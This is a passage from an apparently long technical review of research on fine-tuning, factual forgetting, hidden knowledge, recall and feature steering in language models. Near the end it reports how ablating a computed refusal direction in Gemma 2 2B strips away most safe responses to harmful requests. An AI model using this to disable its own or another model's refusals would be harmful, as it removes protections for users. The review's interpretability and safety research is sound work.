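|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All | Known only | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| MLP only | Known and unknown | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
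| Attention only | Known and unknown | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |

Training on known facts alone did almost no harm, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the damage. Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept most of the old ones. Training only the MLP layers gave nearly the same result as training the whole model.

The model's score on held-out facts depended roughly on how many new facts it learned, whichever weights it used to learn them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of each MLP, the model learned 8.6% of the unknown facts and scored 0.918 on the held-out ones. When they trained a different part, it learned 24.2% and scored 0.883. The results above therefore don't show that attention layers are safe to train and MLP layers are not.

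The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose held-out accuracy was about 85% after standard training and 95% to 97% after training on known facts alone. It is less clear whether attention-only training protects larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in these models, training the whole attention block did not prevent the drop in accuracy, and only training a single matrix within it did. That claim conflicts with their table for the smaller model.

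### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

For developers who want to add facts, such as the details of a new product, Kaplan and colleagues adapted self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher for the version in training. *InstructReplay* (2026) traces this way of preserving old behavior to Learning without Forgetting, a 2016 method that matches an earlier model's outputs instead of holding its weights in place.

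The model first trains for one epoch on known facts, which teaches it the answer format. The researchers freeze a copy as the teacher, then train the student on known and unknown facts together. The student minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The task loss is the usual one for predicting the training answers. The other term compares the student with the teacher. For a training example with $n$ tokens, not counting padding, it is

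$$L_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\sum_{v} q_j(v)\,\log\frac{q_j(v)}{p_j(v)}.$$

Here $q_j(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $j$, and $p_j(v)$ is the student's. Both models divide their token scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and equals zero when they match. Training averages the result over a batch of examples. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 concentrates the comparison on the most likely tokens. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is set to 1.

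The two terms conflict on an unknown fact because the teacher lacks the answer too. The task loss is strong enough to teach the fact, while the penalty discourages other changes to the predictions. With this method, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, only slightly fewer than under standard training. It scored 0.908 on the held-out facts, about 2 points below the peak, compared with a drop of about 15 points without the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ protected old facts better but made the model learn new ones more slowly.

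Methods that restrict changes to the weights did much worse. LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.834 on held-out facts, and a penalty on the distance from an earlier set of weights scored 0.809. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge, scored 0.826. A stronger version of this penalty raised the score to 0.869, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The researchers had no access to the pretraining data, so they estimated each weight's importance from a sample of known facts, which may have put this method at a disadvantage. The LoRA result is more worrying in practice because a developer might assume that small added matrices do little harm to stored facts.

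### A test on ordinary instructions

Few developers fine-tune on thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned those facts into short questions. The researchers set aside 1,000 of these questions and tested the model on the 229 that SliCK classed as HighlyKnown. They also measured the general quality of its responses to 200 instructions with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each response with a reference response.

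| Training method | Factual accuracy before training | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs | Responses preferred by the judge, after 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.821 | 0.869 | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.860 | 47.2% |

The pretrained model scored about 0.820 on the factual questions, and the judge preferred 38.8% of its responses. All three methods improved the responses. Standard training lowered factual accuracy, but the two protective methods raised it, which at face value suggests that fine-tuning with them made the model recall more.

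The gains more likely came from the model learning the answer format better. The pretrained model had already stated all 229 facts consistently when prompted with example questions and answers in SliCK, so its score of 0.820 probably reflects difficulty with the way the test asked for them. Training on instructions could remove that difficulty without affecting recall. Standard training also improved accuracy at first, reaching the highest score of any run before accuracy fell. The final gains are small, at about seven more correct answers for self-distillation and ten for attention-only training.

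Format can have a much larger effect than this. *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions, then tested it on general trivia. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. Putting four example questions and answers in the prompt recovered 90.0% of the 300. If fine-tuning instead moved a model's answers closer to the format the test expected, the gain would be equally misleading.

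This problem is less serious in the controlled experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, because the training and test questions had the same format. The model kept answering the known training questions almost perfectly while losing the held-out facts. Showing a recall gain on Alpaca would require giving the model example answers both before and after fine-tuning, and including facts that it could state only sometimes.

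### Three explanations for the loss

One explanation for the loss is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer, so it may learn to answer out of habit and rely less on its knowledge. Another is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts would push out old ones once the weights are nearly full. A third is that similar entities interfere with each other. If the model represents a new place in nearly the same way as an old one, storing a fact about the new place could disturb what the model knows about the old one.

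Kaplan and colleagues compared the three by teaching the model which country each invented place is in. Some places had name-like labels, which they made by cutting real names into tokens and recombining them. For example, Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned both kinds to real countries at random and used the same question wording for both. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

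Fine-tuning on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, while fine-tuning on a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4. Limited capacity can't explain the difference, since the model had to store the same number of facts in both cases. A general habit of answering can't explain it either, because both kinds of training rewarded an answer to every question. Replacing the country names with invented names or random labels barely changed the results, with losses of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for random identifiers.

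The researchers also created intermediate cases by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like label with tokens from random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of these labels and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

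| Label | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence for interference, particularly because the similarities come from the model before it saw the new facts. It also counts against a simple version of the argument in *MixSD* (2026), which attributes forgetting to training on answers the model would have been unlikely to write. The countries assigned to random identifiers were just as arbitrary as the others, yet learning them did little harm.

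The model might still learn a narrower habit, which is harder to rule out, of guessing when a label looks like a place name but not when it looks like a database entry. The experiment also measured only the loss of known facts, not whether the model became more willing to invent answers about unfamiliar places. A habit of answering could still have a large effect on that willingness.

### Why similar names interfere

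Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simplified model of storage in which one matrix holds every fact. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory is

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x.$$

$s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. For the subject Milan, Italy should score higher than every other country.

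Now suppose that training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to country $y$ for Bergadena before the training step. The loss is $-\log p_{\text{Greece}}$. Its derivative with respect to the score of country $y$ is $p_y - 1$ for Greece and $p_y$ for every other country. Since each score is $u_y^{\top} W k_{\text{Bergadena}}$, the chain rule gives

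$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W} = (\bar{u} - u_{\text{Greece}})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y.$$

A training step moves the weights against this gradient by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$, so

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}.$$

The question about Milan uses the same matrix. Its scores therefore change as well, by

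$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W\,k_{\text{Milan}} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is 0.7, the push towards Greece is 70% as strong for Milan as for Bergadena. If it is zero, Milan's scores do not change. If the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, Milan's score for Greece rises relative to its score for Italy by $\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{Greece}} + p_{\text{Italy}})$ times the overlap.

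One such push rarely matters, but thousands add up. Those towards different countries partly cancel, so the total behaves like a random walk. For a held-out subject $h$, let $S_h$ be the sum of its squared overlaps with all the new subjects, $m_h$ the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, and $d$ the number of entries in each vector. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),$$

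where $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely as new facts grow more numerous or more similar to old ones, and less likely when the model was confident to begin with.

The derivation also suggests why self-distillation works better than a penalty on the weights. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation restrains those changes directly. A weight penalty limits the size of $\Delta W$ regardless of which old facts overlap with the new one. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, the loss on 10,000 name-like places shrank from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens made no difference.

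However, the formula does not fit the measured similarities very well. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000 on average, while ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points and the places caused a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that much of the 0.45 is a similarity common to all place questions. If the new answers are spread evenly over many countries, the pushes through this common part should cancel almost completely, leaving only the effect of similarity between particular names.

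*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) offers some support for this reading. The researchers pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people. When the new answers came from the same range as those in B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. When the new answers were spread over both ranges, recall of A only declined slowly. In their analysis, the part that all keys have in common moves every old fact in the same direction, which hides the facts in A without erasing them, while overlaps between particular keys accumulate and do lasting damage. Some facts that a model stops recalling after fine-tuning can therefore still be in its weights, and steering might recover some of them.

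### Which knowledge suffers most

Facts that a model knows less securely should be easier to lose, because the correct answer has a smaller lead over the alternatives. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% before fine-tuning to about 43% after standard training, a loss of 21 points compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts. Self-distillation kept accuracy on MaybeKnown facts at about 58%.

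Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, by contrast, was only about 15% to 17% at the start and stayed near 14% under standard training. When the model trained on HighlyKnown facts alone, this accuracy dropped to 4% or 5%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that training on the most familiar facts can make a model worse at stating the least familiar ones.

The choice of known facts used in fine-tuning affects accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model trained only on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. The two models were almost equally accurate on HighlyKnown questions. Developers can also filter or rewrite training answers to fit the model's existing knowledge, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several such methods.

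The damage also depends on how the new facts are distributed across question types. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then used half of those for fine-tuning and half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

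When the fine-tuning questions about one attribute all concerned unknown people, accuracy on known people fell by more than half for that attribute, for example from 65.0% to 32.2% for death years. The other three attributes, for which the model still trained on known facts, lost little accuracy. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on the attribute. In the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, the affected attribute lost an average of 74% of its original accuracy, so the effect is not limited to small models.

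Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. When the remaining known facts stayed in the training set, accuracy fell gradually until most of the facts were unknown. When the researchers removed the known facts, even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy. For example, if a company adds a few new products to an otherwise familiar training set, and every question about a launch date concerns one of them, the model could get worse at launch dates it already knew. Part of the drop in the experiment may have occurred because removing the known facts also left fewer training questions about that attribute.

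The damage coincided with weaker attention to the person's name when the model began its answer. The model presumably relied more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, the damage shrank considerably. But changes to the attention weights can't be the root cause, because Kaplan and colleagues trained only the MLP layers and saw just as much damage. Attention can still shift in that case, because the MLP layers change its inputs.

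Training on unknown facts reduced accuracy more on questions with similar wording than on questions with similar meaning. In this test, the model trained on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number. Accuracy on the same kind of question about known people fell by 25.6% relative to training on known facts. It fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. The invented place Bergadena resembles Bergamo both in spelling and in being a place, so the experiment with invented places doesn't show which resemblance lowered accuracy on real places with similar names.

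Dang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, KnownPatch, which trains a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order gave lower accuracy. KnownPatch still helped substantially when the final portion left out one attribute. None of the test facts appeared in the final portion, so the model must still have had them in its weights after learning the new ones.

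## Facts a model stores but fails to state

Reweighting can make a model abstain more often, but it can make the model answer more questions correctly only if the model already stores facts that it fails to state. Damaged models seem to store such facts, since some recover old answers without being shown them again. Several studies have also looked for such facts in undamaged models, by reading activations or changing the conditions under which the models answer.

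### Recognizing an answer without producing it

Suppose a model says that Edmund Harle died in York, but would rate "Whitby" above every other town if it had to score the candidates. It would then hold the fact in some form without stating it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a measure of knowledge on this idea. For each question, they collect a set $C$ of correct answers, which may be worded differently, and a set $I$ of plausible wrong ones. They then compute

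$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|I|}\sum_{a \in C}\,\sum_{b \in I}\mathbf{1}\left[S(a) > S(b)\right],$$

where $S(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. $K$ is therefore the share of correct-wrong pairs that the scores put in the right order.

The score can come from a model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than any score based on outputs, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

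The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe on separate questions. One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B scored the candidates as follows.

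| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight correct-wrong pairs, the model's probabilities of writing each answer put three in the right order, so $K$ is 0.375, while the probe orders all eight correctly.

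Averaged across all models and relations, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary a lot between models.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Some of these cases may be luck, especially where the model gave few different wrong answers. The rest would be facts that the model is unlikely to produce even with more sampling. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answers had been added to the candidates.

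*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes that such knowledge is hidden. In a controlled test of judging whether answers were valid, the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the answers almost as well as a probe did. The probe's ranking score was higher by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' stated verdicts were much worse because they favored one of the two words too strongly. Correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in the smaller model and from 85% to 94% in the larger.

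Whether the information shows up in activations or in output scores matters little for reweighting, as long as the model fails to use it when it writes an answer. A more damaging result from the same paper is that, on new data, a simple baseline using ten surface features of the answers did as well as the probes or better. A probe might therefore respond partly to how an answer looks. *Inside-Out* reduces this risk by comparing answers to the same question, but doesn't remove it.

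### Failure to store and failure to recall

Probes need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) used only a model's answers to separate facts it hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't access. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

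To test whether a model stores a fact, researchers gave it the part of an article that precedes the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. This imitates pretraining, in which the model probably saw the same article. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

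The models answered each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among those the judge could mark right or wrong, the two criteria are

$$\text{stored: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{recalled: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5,$$

where $E$ contains the two tasks with the passage and $Q$ the four questions without it. One success is enough to show storage, but recall has to work for every wording and in both directions. The researchers tested storage with reasoning switched off, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. They tested recall both with and without reasoning, the text that many models write for themselves before answering.

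Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts did not fall in the same way, and reached 40% without reasoning.

The difference was clearest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts about popular subjects but only 63.3% of those about obscure ones. A false answer about someone like Harle may therefore come from poor recall more often than it seems.

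These figures depend on a strict definition of recall. A model that can say where Oasis first played but can't name the band when given the club counts as failing. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when only questions in the article's direction counted, and 74% when only reverse questions did. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, which suggests the models had learned the link but could not produce the answer when asked in reverse. The tested facts also come from Wikipedia, and facts a model hasn't stored probably cause a larger share of errors on specialized tests such as AA-Omniscience.

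A hint shorter than a 100-word passage can also correct an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, excluding questions with one-token answers. A random first token lowered accuracy.

A corrected answer doesn't prove that the model stored the fact, because the hint contains information. A model that had never read about Harle might still turn "Whit" into "Whitby" just because Whitby is a town. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones that led to the same type of answer and had been given equal probability by the model. The models continued the correct openings more confidently and could also reach most of the corrected answers through their own reasoning, but they rarely found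 the right opening unaided. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors when the correct first token had ranked second to fifth among the model's predictions, but fewer than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

### Reasoning and training as aids to recall

Reasoning helps with mathematics by breaking problems into steps, but it also helps models answer questions that have no steps to work through, such as where someone died. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but not recalled directly. For facts the models had not stored, the figure was 5–20%. This difference is consistent with reasoning mainly helping a model recall facts it has already stored.

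Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure in all three models on both SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, but accuracy on a single answer also improved.

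Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy began to fall when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and filler never matched real reasoning.

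The rest of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from recalling related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the facts from its list in the prompt, leaving out the answer, and the model again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. A list of kings also makes counting easier, but across the two datasets, short lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, even after the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer.

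Recalling facts while reasoning can also spread errors to the final answer. On SimpleQA Verified, final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts that stated facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified. The researchers needed a search engine to check those facts, so the gain shows what better reasoning could achieve rather than what the model can do alone.

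Models may also need training to reason well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not reason as well as they can on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning.

Fine-tuning can also improve recall without any reasoning text. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct short answers and tested them on facts that did not appear in training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. When the researchers sampled 256 answers per question, the original model could produce most of the same answers, so training had mainly made existing answers more likely. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right before training.

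Some of the gain may come from the model declining less often or learning what kind of answer is expected, but the result is still direct evidence that fine-tuning can help a model state facts it was not taught during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports this interpretation, because training on rare facts enabled the model to produce common facts of other kinds that it previously could not.

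### Recovering facts after harmful fine-tuning

Dimakopoulos and colleagues tried to use steering to recover stored facts from models that fine-tuning had damaged. Their method, MoRFI (Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification), searches for features that grow steadily stronger or weaker as the share of unknown facts in the training data rises.

They used SliCK to sort the facts in EntityQuestions separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. For each model, they built seven training sets of equal size, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were unknown. They trained on each set in separate runs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs, plus one run that stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, always before epoch 10. As with PaLM 2-S, unknown facts lowered test accuracy, especially after long training.

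The researchers then ran the tuned models on the development questions and passed the activations from the middle layer through existing SAEs, with 32,768 features for Llama and Gemma and 65,536 for Mistral. Let $\bar f_k(p)$ be the average strength of feature $k$ in models trained with $p$ percent unknown facts, taken over all questions and training lengths. The total change in the feature is

$$\Delta_k = \bar f_k(100) - \bar f_k(0).$$

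A few unusual questions or one odd training run could cause a large change, so the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the questions, with replacement, and recalculated the averages for each. A feature passed if two statistical tests both showed a steady trend across the seven mixtures and its change was among the 1,000 largest in that direction. The researchers kept only features that passed in all 1,000 samples, which left between 160 and 713 rising or falling features per model, at most 2.2% of the total.

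The researchers then tested these features by steering the most damaged version of each model, which had been trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. They added and subtracted each listed feature at a fixed strength, kept up to 40 that improved accuracy most, and searched for the best strength for each. The table gives accuracy on the development questions.

| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Same, with best single feature | Share of gap recovered |
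|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.238 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.360 | 0.191 | 0.227 | 21% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.319 | 0.157 | 0.219 | 38% |

The last column divides the improvement by the gap between the two trained models. For Llama, that is

$$\frac{0.238 - 0.178}{0.333 - 0.178} = \frac{0.060}{0.155} \approx 39\%.$$

Steering a single feature recovers between a fifth and two-fifths of the difference. All three steered models remain well below the versions trained on known facts, so steering repaired only part of the damage.

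The paper also reports that, of the questions the damaged model got wrong and the steered model got right, the model trained on known facts also got 72–87% right (77.7% for the best Llama feature). One of the paper's captions describes this figure as the share of lost knowledge that steering restored, which doesn't match the paper's formal definition.

That overlap is higher than chance would produce. The damaged Llama missed 82.2% of the questions, and the version trained on known facts answered 33.3% of them all correctly, so the latter can have answered at most 41% of the missed questions correctly. If steering had corrected missed questions at random, the expected overlap would also be at most 41%.

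However, easy guesses may explain some of the overlap. For the best Llama feature, at least 31% of the newly correct answers name the country where something was created, and at least another 22% concern the country a place is in or a capital city. These questions have few plausible answers, so two models could agree by guessing the same common answer. Two other effective Llama features respond to places and regions, and steering with them might work partly by making a place name more likely.

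### What the steering results can establish

As a control, Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered with ten features that had no trend and barely changed during fine-tuning. These mostly lowered accuracy or had little effect. The comparison favors MoRFI, because the researchers picked its ten features as the best of at least 160 candidates but did not select the controls this way. In a harder test, they steered with features that MoRFI had rejected even though they changed a lot between the two extreme mixtures. Only 11% of these improved accuracy in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. This suggests that a large change is a poor guide to a feature's effect, though here too the researchers chose MoRFI's best features from a larger pool.

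The gains held on 10,481 test questions that were not used to select features and strengths. The four leading features for each model raised accuracy on these questions by an average of 21.9% in Llama, 10.4% in Gemma and 31.3% in Mistral, relative to the damaged model. The best Llama feature improved accuracy by 33% after 50 epochs of training, but by only 8% in the version that stopped early, which is closer to what a developer would release.

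The best features for Llama and Mistral both weakened as the share of unknown facts rose, yet the largest gains came from subtracting them, which pushed the activations further in the direction that fine-tuning had already moved them. These results do not fit well with the idea that steering works by undoing what fine-tuning did to a feature. In Gemma, the best feature had also weakened, but adding it back helped.

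For the twelve leading features, steering also moved the middle-layer activations about 2 to 4 times the distance between those of the models trained on known and unknown facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore say that steering does not restore the internal state of the model trained on known facts, and suggest that later layers may correct for imprecise steering. They also say that their results do not establish these features as the mechanism of forgetting. Interference between similar entities could have caused the forgetting even if steering along some other direction partly compensates for it. Because the method treats the features only as directions to try, it does not require them to be concepts that the model really uses, which some researchers doubt they are.

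## Whether fine-tuning reuses concepts the model already has

MoRFI's results don't show whether a fine-tuned model still uses the concepts it had before, as reweighting assumes. Several groups have tested this assumption by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. Their studies examined refusals, reasoning habits and writing styles, but none measured fabrication. They are evidence about how fine-tuning works in general, and only indirect evidence about whether it can make a model more truthful.

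### A definition that can be tested

Take one token of a text. Let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer before fine-tuning, and $h'$ the residual stream at the same place afterwards. An SAE trained on the original model gives

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k v_k + e, \qquad h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f'_k v_k + e',$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the parts that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The directions $v_k$ are the same in both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives

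$$h' - h = \sum_k (f'_k - f_k)\,v_k + (e' - e).$$

The sum contains every change in the strength of existing features. Fine-tuning has only reweighted these features if the sum accounts for the change across many texts and the leftover term, $e' - e$, has no pattern of its own. If fine-tuning had created a new feature with direction $u$, the leftover would contain a multiple of $u$ wherever the new concept came up. An old direction can also rotate a little during training, which falls between reweighting an existing feature and creating a new one.

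A sparse autoencoder could represent almost any vector by adding together enough features, so the distinction between reusing existing concepts and learning new ones is meaningful only if it is limited to a few features at a time.

Fine-tuning counts as reweighting only if the model also learns no new facts, and examining features alone can't establish that. If a developer trains a model on "Edmund Harle died in Whitby", Harle's name may start to activate a Whitby feature that the model already had. The model has then learned a fact, even though the only change is in how strongly the name activates the feature. A study of reweighting therefore also needs a test of what the model knew before fine-tuning, such as SliCK.

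To test whether fine-tuning added new directions, researchers can apply the original model's SAE, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's activations. The SAE should reconstruct these about as well as the original activations if fine-tuning only reweighted existing features, though different features would be active. If fine-tuning added directions, the reconstruction errors should grow, and an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model should reconstruct its activations clearly better.

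### Chat models and refusal

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran this test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each pair was a pretrained model and the chat model its developers made from it. The researchers trained SAEs on the pretrained models at three depths and measured the share of variation in the activations that the SAEs left unexplained. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

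Switching from pretraining text to conversations raised that share by about 5%. Switching from the pretrained model to the chat model added only 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even though they used only a quarter as much training text.

The SAEs might have transferred well because fine-tuning barely changed the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues examined the 13–17% of tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The researchers take this to confirm that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts. The results do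 show that the SAE captured something specific to the chat model, but the error is large enough that fine-tuning may also have added new directions.

Their case study of refusal is more convincing because it tests effects on behavior. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then looked for the SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions, one set in the chat model and one in the pretrained model, and tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each set.

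| | 64 features from the chat model | 64 features from the pretrained model | True refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true direction | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 10% | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% | – |

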